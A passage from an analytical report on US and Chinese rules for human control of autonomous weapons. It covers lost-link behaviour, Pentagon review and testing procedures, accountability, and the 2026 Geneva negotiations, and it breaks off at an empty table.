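The current directive treats a lost link mainly as a kind of failure. Its glossary lists jamming and "communications degradation" among the causes of failure, and designers must reduce the probability and consequences of failures. The Department of Defense adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". The directive sets no default behavior for a weapon that loses contact, so the weapon may carry on, circle, return or destroy itself, as long as it stays within its limits and meets the other requirements.

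Under the directive's glossary, operators must be able to stop an operator-supervised weapon even during a failure, and jamming is one cause of failure. On a strict reading, the definition excludes a munition that operators can stop only by radio, because jamming could block the command. A ship's gun with a wired switch would qualify. The directive does not specify whether officials should apply the definitions this strictly.

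### A missile twenty seconds away

The figures in this example and the next are illustrative. A ship's radar detects an anti-ship missile 6 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, so the missile will reach the ship in 20 seconds. The computer takes 5 seconds to confirm the detection. The ship's automatic gun opens fire when the missile is 1.5 kilometres away, 15 seconds after detection. After the confirmation, the crew has 10 seconds to stop the gun before its first shot.

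A person can press a switch to halt this weapon within 10 seconds, but rarely has time to find a good reason to do so. The officer cannot easily check whether a fast approaching object is a missile or a friendly jet, unless the crew already knew that a jet was due. According to the United Nations transcript, Singapore's delegate made a similar point in Geneva, saying that because threats arrive in seconds, a person would probably be unable to "intervene meaningfully" while an air defence system was operating.

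The Chinese phrase doesn't forbid the gun's automatic mode, because it requires only a veto. A literal "at any time" is harder to meet. The switch is enough if the phrase applies to the gun as a whole, because the crew can always prevent the next burst. But if it applies to every shell, it rules out all guns, since nobody can call back a shell in the air. The American wording on override has a similar weakness, because if the approaching object turns out to be a friendly jet, stopping the gun after the first burst may be too late to prevent unacceptable damage.

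### A munition that loses its link halfway

The second example is the loitering munition over farmland, this time with a radio link. It starts searching for rocket launchers at 14:00 and will destroy itself at 15:00 if it has found none. At 14:30 the link fails. Five minutes later, scouts report that the launchers have left and farm trucks are arriving. Unless the link returns, nobody can halt the munition for the last half hour of its search.

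What happens next depends on a choice that the designers made much earlier. They could have programmed the munition to:

- carry on until 15:00, which leaves up to 30 minutes of searching that nobody can stop
- carry on for 5 minutes in case the link returns, and then give up, which would end the search just as the scouts report
- circle without attacking until the link returns or the time runs out
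- destroy itself at once, which would waste the munition whenever there was brief interference

One way to build the last option is a dead man's switch. The munition needs a signal from the operator every 10 seconds, say, and shuts down if the signal doesn't come. The operator can stop it within 10 seconds by no longer transmitting, even when the enemy is jamming, but the enemy can also stop it by jamming the signal. China's delegate told the expert group that some small weapons already deactivate automatically when they lose their connection.

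So requiring that a human be able to suspend an attack "at any time" rules out a munition that keeps searching for targets after its radio has failed, but it does not strictly require a radio that nobody can jam. Read literally, the requirement would also be violated in the last moments of almost any attack. If a munition takes 6 seconds to dive and 2 seconds to receive and carry out a command, an order given in the last 2 seconds comes too late. Finland's delegate pointed out that every weapon has such a point of no return, although a weapon's own software may be able to abort later than a person can.

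A strict reading would also exclude ordinary fire-and-forget missiles, and China is unlikely to want that. The more plausible reading is that people must be able to suspend the weapon until shortly before impact, and perhaps only if it counts as a "relevant" weapon.

The table shows whether built-in limits are enough in each example, assuming that the ship's gun has a working switch and that the munition keeps operating until 15:00.

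| Text | Ship's gun | Munition after 14:30 |
|---|---|---|
| US directive, time and area rule | Limits are enough for this rule; the gun also needs an override to skip senior review | Enough, if an hour's search of that area matches the commander's intention |
| US "governable" principle, if the weapon uses AI | The switch meets it | Doubtful, since the munition could misbehave until 15:00 unless it detects the fault itself |
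| China's 2021 clause, in English | Limits are not enough; the switch meets it | Arguably met if the designers made a serious effort to keep the link working |
| China's 2022 acceptable class | Limits are not enough; the switch meets the suspension test | Not enough, so the munition is not acceptable, though it is not banned either |
| Geneva draft of December 2025 | A self-deactivation mechanism or the switch would do | The self-destruct mechanism is enough |

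Restricting a munition's targets can partly make up for the lack of a communication link. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A munition that nobody can contact may attack the bus on outdated information. The ICRC proposes limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. This would reduce the risk because the status of such objects, rocket launchers for example, is much less likely to change. It would not help if the munition mistook a farm truck for a launcher.

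### Why jamming makes a permanent link costly

If a military makes its weapons stop when they lose contact, jamming becomes an easy defence for the enemy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that jamming cuts the link to 60% of munitions. If a commander launches 20, only 8 continue, and she would have to launch 50 to keep 20 searching. If the munitions are designed to continue without the link, all 20 keep searching, but nobody can stop the 12 that have lost contact.

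A link has drawbacks even when it works. Radio transmissions can reveal where the operator and the munition are, and over long distances the operator may need a relay aircraft or a satellite. An enemy who can forge the stop command can also switch the weapon off. The directive requires cybersecurity and protection against tampering partly to keep unauthorised parties from interfering.

A military can reduce these drawbacks by sending only a short, coded order to stop, which is much easier to get through interference than continuous video. The operator may not see the munition's video, but she could still cancel the attack if she hears of a ceasefire. Such a link would largely satisfy China's wording without constant remote supervision. Strong jamming could still block the order, so designers must still decide whether the munition should carry on in that case.

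In its 2022 paper, China describes the main purpose of autonomy as reducing dependence "on human and external resources" and helping weapons survive on the battlefield. But a weapon that people can suspend at any time has to keep some of that dependence, and the paper does not resolve this tension. China also asks countries to consider "the confrontation on the modern battlefields" when they regulate acceptable weapons, which could be a reason to relax the link requirement where jamming is heavy. However, its definition of an acceptable weapon has no exception for jamming.

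### Interruption and deactivation in Geneva

Under the December 2025 rolling text of the GGE on LAWS, states should ensure that the weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. The "and/or" makes human intervention and automatic shutdown alternatives, so a timer can take the place of a person with a stop button. The draft doesn't mention pausing an attack and resuming it later. Other measures limit the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and a weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. The farmland munition, for example, could not extend its own search to 16:00.

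During the final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, Ireland proposed a stronger requirement that people retain the capacity to give effect to their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore called this impossible to put into practice, and Finland wanted to delete the quoted phrase because it could imply that an operator must always be able to intervene.

Norway replied that the proposal did not require constant direct control, but that if the law requires a new judgment when circumstances change, people must be able to apply that judgment to the weapon then. This answer works well for the farmland, where the scouts' report at 14:35 plainly calls for a new decision. It is less helpful for the ship, where the attack ends before anyone can reconsider it. Pakistan added that acting carefully is different from having the capacity to act. The commander might have been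 very careful at 14:00 and still have no way to stop the munition at 14:35.

The United States objected to the words "in a timely manner", arguing that humanitarian law sets no abstract time limits on how long a weapon operates. Borrowing from the CCW's protocol on mines, it proposed measures "to the extent feasible" to neutralise or deactivate a weapon once it no longer served its military purpose. To address concerns about long gaps between a human decision and its effects, it also suggested measures, where feasible, to "redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement". This comes closer than anything in the directive to having a human able to suspend an engagement, though the American delegate stressed that intervention is sometimes not feasible. That would presumably include cases where the communications link is jammed.

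China proposed a weaker provision, which its delegate read out in English: "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities should be incorporated as needed" when states develop these weapons. The phrase "as needed" lets a government decide that a particular weapon needs no such capability, and the wording does not require that someone always be able to use the capability. China also wanted to keep a sentence making clear that human control need not be constant, and it objected to another clause partly because it might lead to constant control.

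China also objected to listing scale, duration and geographical scope among the limits, and suggested keeping only the types of targets. Its delegate argued that what matters is whether an attack meets the legal principles, and that different battlefields call for different measures. That argument is somewhat persuasive against any fixed list. But if both Chinese amendments had been adopted, a government that restricted the types of targets and decided that the weapon needed no deactivation mechanism could have fielded the farmland munition with no radio and no deadline and still complied with these two measures. The American proposals kept the limits on duration and area as examples of ways to reduce civilian harm.

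The Red Cross objected less to the idea of a minimum. Its delegate noted that the clause on deactivation then under discussion required only that users *can* deactivate the weapon, not that they do so in every attack. The Red Cross argued that states should not treat the measures as optional, because they were already so general. On 4 September, before the group adopted its report, Türkiye stated for the record that the text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript.

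China's delegation may have asked for less because a Geneva text could become a binding rule, while the 2021 and 2022 papers are not binding. It may also regard the ability to suspend a weapon at any time as a goal for some weapons rather than a minimum for all of them. Either way, other governments have good reason to ask Beijing whether it would accept the sentence in its 2022 paper as a treaty obligation.

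## Testing, approval and responsibility

Before soldiers use an autonomous munition, their military needs to know whether it can distinguish a rocket launcher from a farm truck and whether it will stop when its time limit expires. The United States has published a procedure for determining this, while China has published a few principles that such a procedure might follow.

### A munition goes through the directive

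Suppose the US Army wants to buy the munition from the farmland attack. The rules are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not cover laboratory work, early prototypes or field experiments, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*. The Army could therefore build a few munitions and fly them over a test range without senior approval.

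It needs that approval before "formal development", which for most smaller programmes begins once engineers have completed and reviewed a preliminary design. It needs approval again before fielding (operational use), even if it is a prototype. Three senior officials must agree each time.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
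| Human judgment | The design allows for it | The weapon, its screens, doctrine and training have been shown to allow for it |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | The safeguards are in place, and somebody is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
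| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

At the first review, officials also check that the weapon will stay within the intended time and area, and that its targeting method accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A working group of officials from the policy, acquisition, research, testing, legal and AI offices and the Joint Staff supports the reviewers. It can also advise the Army beforehand on whether the munition needs a review.

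Demonstrating human judgment may be the hardest requirement. For the munition, it could mean an exercise in which officers receive conflicting reports about civilians in the fields and have to decide whether to launch. The directive sets no pass mark, so the three officials must decide how well the officers have to do.

### How much testing is enough

The directive requires both verification and validation. Verification establishes that engineers built the weapon to its specification, while validation establishes that the specification suits the job. If the munition recognises its stored launcher profile perfectly, but that profile also fits a truck loaded with irrigation pipes, the munition passes verification but fails validation.

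Engineers use developmental tests to find and fix faults. In operational tests, typical users try the weapon in realistic conditions. The directive requires these conditions to include an enemy who adapts. For the munition, testers would need to set up decoys, jam its signals and hide launchers under nets. They must also look for unexpected behaviour that arises when a system's parts work together.

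The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the standards for developmental testing. A separate office, headed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the standards for operational testing. That office approves test plans only for major programmes and others on its oversight list. A cheap munition may not be on the list, in which case the Army would still have to test it rigorously, but no outside office would approve the plan.

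The Department also wants "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy, but the directive gives no numbers. A stricter threshold requires much more testing. Suppose the Army wants to be 95% confident that the munition mistakes fewer than 1 in 100 farm vehicles for launchers. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of getting through *n* independent encounters without a mistake would be 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls below 5% at 299 encounters. The Army would therefore need 299 encounters without a mistake. To show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, it would need 2,995.

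Testers can run some encounters without a live munition, by flying its camera past vehicles or using simulation. But the results apply only to vehicles, weather and ground similar to those in the tests.

The directive requires engineers to test software changes made after initial operational testing to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features. The weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Using a munition in a city after it was approved for farmland would probably require a new review, but a series of small updates might not.

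### Lawyers and operators

The secretary of the Army must ensure that lawyers review whether the munition is consistent with domestic and international law, in particular the law of war. The Department's general counsel coordinates on the reviews of weapons that go to the three senior officials. Even if the lawyers find that a weapon can be used lawfully, a commander could still use it unlawfully by sending it into fields full of harvesters.

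The Army must also certify that operators have the training to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, and keep that training under review. Operators and commanders need to understand the weapon's limits in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. The commander in the farmland attack might benefit most from learning how quickly false matches increase as more civilian vehicles enter the area.

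### Weapons that skip the senior review

Four groups of weapons do not need the approval of the three officials:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the Department intends them to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base or crewed platform against urgent or massed attacks, if they target objects only
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, again against objects only
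- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as a jammer

These weapons still need testing and a legal review, and they must allow for human judgment. Officials must also document why an exemption applies. A commander who wants to use a base's defensive gun for another purpose needs specific approval first.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, added in 2023, may be the widest. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" the drone. His example was a robot dog that carries supplies and an autonomous cannon. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them, and the tanks would count as objects even though they usually have people inside. The directive doesn't define defence, though a strict official could object that a machine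 sent towards the enemy is attacking.

The 2023 text also extended the base-defence exemption to networked weapons away from the base they protect. Breaking Defense reads this as allowing such a weapon to fire even when the network fails and no supervisor is on site. But on a strict reading of the directive's glossary, a weapon that people can stop only through the network is not operator-supervised, so it would not be exempt.

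The munition is in none of the four groups because it searches for targets to attack and doesn't defend anything nearby. The Army could still ask for a waiver. In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews. The directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver covers the senior approvals and their criteria. The rules on testing, legal review and human judgment also appear in other parts of the directive, which the waiver provision doesn't mention. So on paper, a waived munition must meet the same basic requirements, but the three officials don't check that it does.

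### What is public about the reviews

Little is publicly known about how often the Pentagon has used its senior review of autonomous weapons. In 2019, more than six years after the Department created the review, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. In January 2023 the Pentagon told campaigners that it could not comment on specific weapons. No later official count appears to be public.

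The 2019 answer could mean that the Department had no weapon that met the conditions, or that it had waived the review for any that did. The first explanation is plausible, because the directive exempts defensive guns and homing missiles, and the most advanced autonomous aircraft and ships were still experimental in 2023. Programme managers may also have designed their weapons to fit an exemption. In that case the review requirement influenced weapons even though no review took place, and a count of reviews would miss that effect.

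Paul Scharre told Breaking Defense that the 2012 text had left officials unsure how to start a review, and that the 2023 version set out the process. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots described the result as "not a policy of self-restraint". These views are compatible, since a clear procedure makes it easier both to approve a good weapon and to reject a bad one. Without published approvals or refusals, outsiders cannot tell how often officials have approved or rejected weapons.

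The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027, finished on 10 June, would write the review process into law and explain what human judgment involves, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Systems would have to allow human supervision, let people intervene or stop them, and keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The munition with no radio would probably not meet these requirements, although it could comply with the directive. The committee does not oppose autonomous weapons, and it also urged the military to "maximize uses" of the technology.

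### China's principles and its treaty duty

China recommends that countries regulate military AI by tier and category, train operators, and make sure new weapons comply with humanitarian law. A tiered system would presumably require closer examination of a munition that learns in flight than of one with a fixed target profile. But China has published no list of tiers and no test for deciding which tier a weapon belongs in. The closest it has come is dividing weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones.

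China, unlike the United States, has a firm legal duty to review new weapons because it is a party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 of the protocol requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article covers every new weapon, so Beijing cannot avoid a review by arguing that a munition is automatic or has only three of the five traits in China's definition of autonomous weapons.

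Little is known about how China carries out these reviews. The article does not prescribe a procedure or require states to publish their findings. No known public document identifies the Chinese office responsible, the evidence it requires or any weapon it has rejected. This lack of information is only weak evidence that the reviews are poor, because the United States does not publish its findings on particular weapons either. The United States does, however, publish its review criteria.

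China's 2016 objection to relying on national weapons reviews applies to its own reviews as much as to American ones. The objection is also a reason for China to describe its review procedure, because other governments cannot judge how much national reviews differ without knowing how both countries conduct them.

### When a lawful order ends badly

Suppose the commander's order was lawful. Recent video showed empty fields, the munition had passed its tests and its operators were certified. But a software update had introduced a fault, and the munition hit a farm truck with two people inside.

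Under the American rules, investigators could question several people. The commander had to use "appropriate care", and on these facts she probably did. The Army had to test the update, and somebody had to monitor the weapon for changes that needed more testing. Under the Department's AI principles, personnel remain responsible for the "development, deployment, and use" of AI. The strike would count as an unintended engagement under the directive. The directive does not specify who is responsible for such an engagement if everybody did their job, and it may be that no individual is at fault.

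The Pentagon's instruction on AI-assisted software development contains some of the clearest wording on responsibility. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that the rules, which took effect on 8 September 2026, hold development teams fully accountable for code that an AI tool has written or changed. A person must also review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. If such a change is faulty, investigators should therefore be able to find the person who approved it.

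China calls the human the "final subject of responsibility". Like the American principles, this rules out blaming the machine, but it sounds stricter because it requires that a person always be responsible. The phrase does not identify that person. Blaming the engineer makes more sense than blaming the commander if a munition has a fault the commander could not have discovered, but not if it works as designed and the commander sends it into a crowded market. China also does not explain how investigators would find the responsible person when several people each made a small contribution, although it raised the problem of accountability in 2016.

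The Senate committee's draft is close to the Chinese wording, since it would require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It also includes a more practical measure, a repository for data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. In the farm truck case, investigators could use the weapon's records to determine whether the update, the stored profile or the choice of area caused the mistake. Without those records, either country's principle would be hard to apply.

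Under international law, each state would still be responsible for an unlawful attack by its armed forces. This may matter more to the victims' families than which officer made the mistake. But state responsibility gives engineers and commanders less personal reason to be careful than individual liability would.

### Faster approvals and fewer testers

In January 2026 a Pentagon memo announced that the Department would become an "AI-first" force (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Several later decisions have prioritized speed in testing and approving weapons.

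Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September is the most detailed example. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than 10 days once lawyers have the information they need. A military service may not repeat another's safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials must issue interim approvals when tests suggest low or manageable risk, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026) reported that Hegseth reissued the memo in November, so some details may have changed.

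Many of these weapons are probably already exempt from the senior review because they defend bases against drones under an operator's supervision, so the legal and safety reviews are among the main checks remaining. Some of the memo's changes are sensible, since a second safety review of an identical gun may add nothing. The deadline for legal reviews is riskier for a new kind of weapon, because lawyers may need further tests to establish what it would hit.

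Also in September, Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare the new autonomous warfare command. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the project's managers will develop a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. A joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment. Users and testers working together can find problems quickly, but an organisation with orders to deploy weapons has less reason than an outside office to report that one isn't ready. A similar concern applies to the Senate committee's draft, which would give a proposed robotics command its own authority over operational testing.

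The Arms Control Association reported that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for the outside office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, by two-thirds. The Senate committee would make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies. The office could hardly add this to its existing work with a third of its current funding, though Congress could refuse the cut.

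A survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, suggests that Pentagon teams follow even existing guidance unevenly. KJZZ reported that the auditors surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the Department's six tenets for responsible AI. But four officials said their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The division that helps staff understand the guidelines had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised posts by February.

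Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The tenets are also guidance in a memo rather than binding instructions. But monitoring is a condition of fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, so an official who still didn't know about monitoring at that point should not get approval.

China has announced no comparable changes to its testing or approval of autonomous weapons. Its main public contributions in 2026 have been statements, such as one in March in which its defence ministry called for "human primacy" and criticised the Pentagon's use of AI. In a June memorandum, Trump similarly accused America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", without naming China or giving an example. Neither government has published enough about its rival's internal reviews to prove its accusation.

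### Limits set by AI companies

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was partly about whether a supplier should have a say in how the military uses its AI. Anthropic wanted a contract that excluded fully autonomous weapons, which would have placed an outside limit on the military in addition to the directive. A future secretary could rewrite the directive or approve a weapon under it, but would have needed the company's agreement to change the contract.

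In June a Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, that the Department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". If that is right, Anthropic was asking the military to give up something it wasn't doing, and little was immediately at stake. But the revised targeting doctrine quoted in the same report says the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". That possibility gave the Pentagon a reason to keep the option open and Anthropic a reason to ask for more than a description of current practice.

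Trump's memorandum strongly supports the Pentagon's position. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they may grant exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum names no company, but Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the termination rule is widely seen as a response to the legal battle with Anthropic.

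The case for preventing a supplier from switching off a weapon during a war is strong. It applies less clearly to limits both sides agree on before the sale, because commanders could plan around those. A supplier may also know about faults in its model that the military's testers have missed. Under the memorandum, it can still report them and propose a fix, but it may not withdraw the model unilaterally. If the military then keeps using the model against the supplier's advice, the supplier is harder to blame for the result.

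### Whether both militaries want reliable weapons

The common claim that both militaries want reliable weapons, despite their rivalry, is largely true. A munition that attacks the wrong vehicle wastes a shot and might hit its own side. An unexpected strike could also start or widen a war that neither government wants. The June memorandum defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", a definition that officers in any army could accept.

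But the definition does not specify what the weapon must do. A missed launcher can keep firing at the commander's own side, whereas a strike on a farm truck mostly harms civilians. Engineers might loosen the target profile so that the munition finds 99% of launchers instead of 95%, but mistakes 4% of farm vehicles for launchers instead of 1%. An officer who counts destroyed launchers may consider the new version more reliable. Military self-interest therefore protects better against weapons that fail to work than against weapons that work but also hit civilians. Both governments' commitments to distinction are meant to correct this, so tests need to measure false matches as carefully as hits.

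A state may also want reliable weapons without accepting reliability as an international obligation. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report from China's state news agency, relayed a Washington Post account of the last day of the September talks in Geneva. American and Russian diplomats reportedly had language removed that would have required systems to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relayed the same account, so the two reports do not confirm each other. If the account is accurate, Washington opposed requiring reliability in an international text, although its own directive requires US weapons to demonstrate it.

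Speed is a more direct problem, because rare errors take a long time to find. If the munition made no mistakes in 50 encounters with farm vehicles, testers could be 95% confident only that its error rate was below about 6%. An army that expects its rival to field a similar weapon next month may accept that result, and the rival may do the same, even if both would prefer to test another 250 encounters.

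The counter-drone memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. This is reasonable for a gun that protects a base, because the same soldiers are at risk from a faulty gun and from the drones if they have no gun. It is less persuasive for the munition over farmland, where delay mainly endangers soldiers and the nearby town, while a faulty weapon endangers the farm workers.

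Project Agincourt's leaders want competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems the military buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They also say they will not declare new systems ready "on paper". Combat reveals faults that a test range misses, but if it replaces some of the earlier testing, the military will discover some of a munition's rare errors only after the munition has hit the wrong vehicle. The leaders' letter of 19 October gives no date for the start of operational testing.

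## How the Geneva talks combined "judgement" and "control"

In September 2026 the parties to the CCW agreed that the lawful use of lethal autonomous weapons needs "control and human judgment". For the previous two years, negotiators had worked with the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the new wording, "human" describes only the judgment. Some delegations had asked for that change, and others accepted it reluctantly.

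### From interaction to a compromise phrase

The expert group began with a different term, "human-machine interaction". Its eleven guiding principles of 2019 kept people responsible for decisions to use weapons, and relied on this interaction at various stages of a weapon's life to keep that use lawful. China used the same term in its 2021 paper. The group's 2019 report also includes a passage under which people have to make certain judgments in good faith, based on the information available to them at the time. The United States and India were still citing this passage seven years later, according to the United Nations transcript of 1 September 2026.

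The group's 2023 report listed more specific limits. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it called on states to limit the types of targets that these weapons can engage and the duration and scope of their operations. India's delegate later pointed out that the list applied only "where necessary". The report might have contained much more, but deciding by consensus encourages cuts. In the United Nations transcript of the March 2026 session, Pakistan's delegate recalled that the 2023 talks had run until one or two in the morning and ended with the group "deleting almost everything".

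For 2024 to 2026, the treaty's parties expanded the group's task to formulating elements of an instrument. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote the rolling text partly to move delegates from political statements to legal and technical detail. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists versions of the text from 26 November 2024 and 12 May 2025, and a background paper by the chair on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September 2025, delegates were still debating what the phrase meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

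Sweden's delegate described the phrase as already a compromise for the many states that had wanted "meaningful human control". It combined Washington's term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control", and "context-appropriate" let the required amount of each vary, much as "appropriate" does in the American directive. The campaign group Article 36 called such terms an "overarching shorthand" that needed more specific obligations to give them substance, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

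### A duty or a means

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 set out the principle that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed to ensure" that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. Under the draft, states "should ensure" such judgement and control through measures that include limits on operations, provisions on deactivation and mission parameters, and a responsible chain of command in which a person assesses the legal obligations and someone pays due regard to ethics. The measures would also confine the weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

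The items on the list are recommendations, since they use the word "should", and the list was open-ended. The sentence stating the principle doesn't use "must" either, so on its face it describes human judgement and control as a means of obeying existing law.

If a government cannot obey the law without human judgement and control, it must have them in practice, whether they are a separate duty or only a means of compliance. But the distinction affects what counts as a violation. Suppose a commander sends a munition over farmland she knows almost nothing about, and by luck it hits a rocket launcher and harms nobody. Under a separate duty of control, her lack of control would itself be a breach. If control is only a means, an investigator would have to show that she broke an existing rule, for example by failing to take feasible precautions.

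In the December draft, the chair moved the reference to human judgement and control from a section on existing humanitarian law to one on obligations specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. This slightly favoured reading it as a separate duty. At the March 2026 session, several states pressed for binding language on context-appropriate human judgement and control, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Egypt proposed a sentence there that it hoped both sides could accept, under which human judgement and control would be "required" in order "to ensure compliance" with humanitarian law. This wording would make them mandatory without creating an independent rule.

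### How "human" moved

By the final session, the draft's central sentence referred to "human judgment and control" and no longer included the adjective "context-appropriate". A separate paragraph listed factors to consider, such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities.

On 11 August 2026 the chair suggested reversing the phrase to "control and human judgment". On 1 September he told the group that a number of delegations found the wording unclear when "human" came directly before "control". To balance the reversal, he added a sentence under which people may exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine from the anticipated effects of the attack that the use will comply with humanitarian law. He called the two changes a package deal.

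The new order allows for controls that no person operates at the time, such as the farmland munition's one-hour timer and the software that keeps the munition inside the search area. The British delegate argued that "human mechanisms of control" are only one part of the controls that the law may require, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon's meeting. Britain considers it most important that people make the legal judgments and that the controls carry them out. Israel objected to the old phrase because it "strongly invites" the reading that somebody must keep controlling the weapon while it operates.

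Portugal replied that control needs to be human too, and that the reversed phrase could allow control without a human in the loop. Egypt objected to the order, arguing that a person first judges whether an attack is lawful and control then gives effect to that judgment. If control came first, Egypt said, a weapon might count as compliant because of its technical mechanisms alone, and human judgment would become an afterthought. Austria could not accept any wording that implied a single approval beforehand was enough.

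Ireland tried to combine the two positions by proposing that people retain the capacity to act on their judgment. It accepted the reversed phrase, and its delegate explained that the retained capacity would prevent "a single pre-activation determination standing in for human judgment indefinitely". Mexico and Panama could accept both the reversal and Ireland's wording. South Korea welcomed the reversal but needed more time to study Ireland's proposal.

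### What the American and Chinese delegations asked for

The American delegation's starting point was that control and human judgment have no status in customary international law. It described them as components of complying with humanitarian law, and said that they "should not be legal rules or standards". Its main requests on 1 September followed from this:

- Leave "human" off "control". The group had never agreed on the term "human control", the delegate said, and weapons have contained automated measures of control for decades.
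- Replace a general reference to international law with the rules "applicable in armed conflict", a phrase from the CCW's preamble. Chile and Human Rights Watch, among others, preferred the wider reference because it would also bring in human rights law.
- Drop the condition that people determine that the use will comply. The United States accepted that people must make certain judgments in good faith, but doubted that existing law requires a specific finding of compliance, or that one is always possible.
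- Explain what "context-appropriate" was meant to capture. In the American proposal, people would use their judgment to decide which measures of control are "feasible", taking into account the setting, the abilities of the people involved and the weapon.
- Settle whether the listed measures are options or always necessary. The Americans preferred a longer list of options. If the list was to be mandatory, they wanted it tied to the rules on attacks, and they found it hard to see how the measures on mission parameters and deactivation would always be necessary.

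These requests form a consistent theory in which a person judges what the law requires, then chooses controls to carry out that judgment, and may do all of this before launch. The United States made much the same argument in 2018 about carrying out a commander's intentions. The word "feasible" gives the commander considerable discretion.

China's amendments on constant control, deactivation and the list of limits mostly reduced the text's requirements for states. On 1 September, China also resisted a proposal on scope that would have exempted a weapon from the text only if people determined both its specific target and the moment of engagement. Its delegate pointed out that passively activated weapons have existed since the First World War, and that their operators cannot know in advance when they will engage a target. China could accept wording that states "may" take the moment of engagement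 into account.

The two delegations therefore had more in common than their governments' published standards suggest. Both opposed constant control and wanted latitude over which measures to use. They differed most clearly on the limits on time and area, which China wanted to remove and the United States did not. China also joined a consensus on a phrase that contains both "control" and "judgment", ten years after it complained that such terms were vague.

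### What the September report kept and dropped

The group adopted its report late on 4 September. The text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story in The Express Tribune. Delegates described the result at a preparatory meeting the following week. Their statements in the United Nations transcript outline the control provisions but seldom give the exact wording.

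| Provision | December 2025 draft | Chair's proposal, debated on 1 September | Adopted report, from delegates' statements |
|---|---|---|---|
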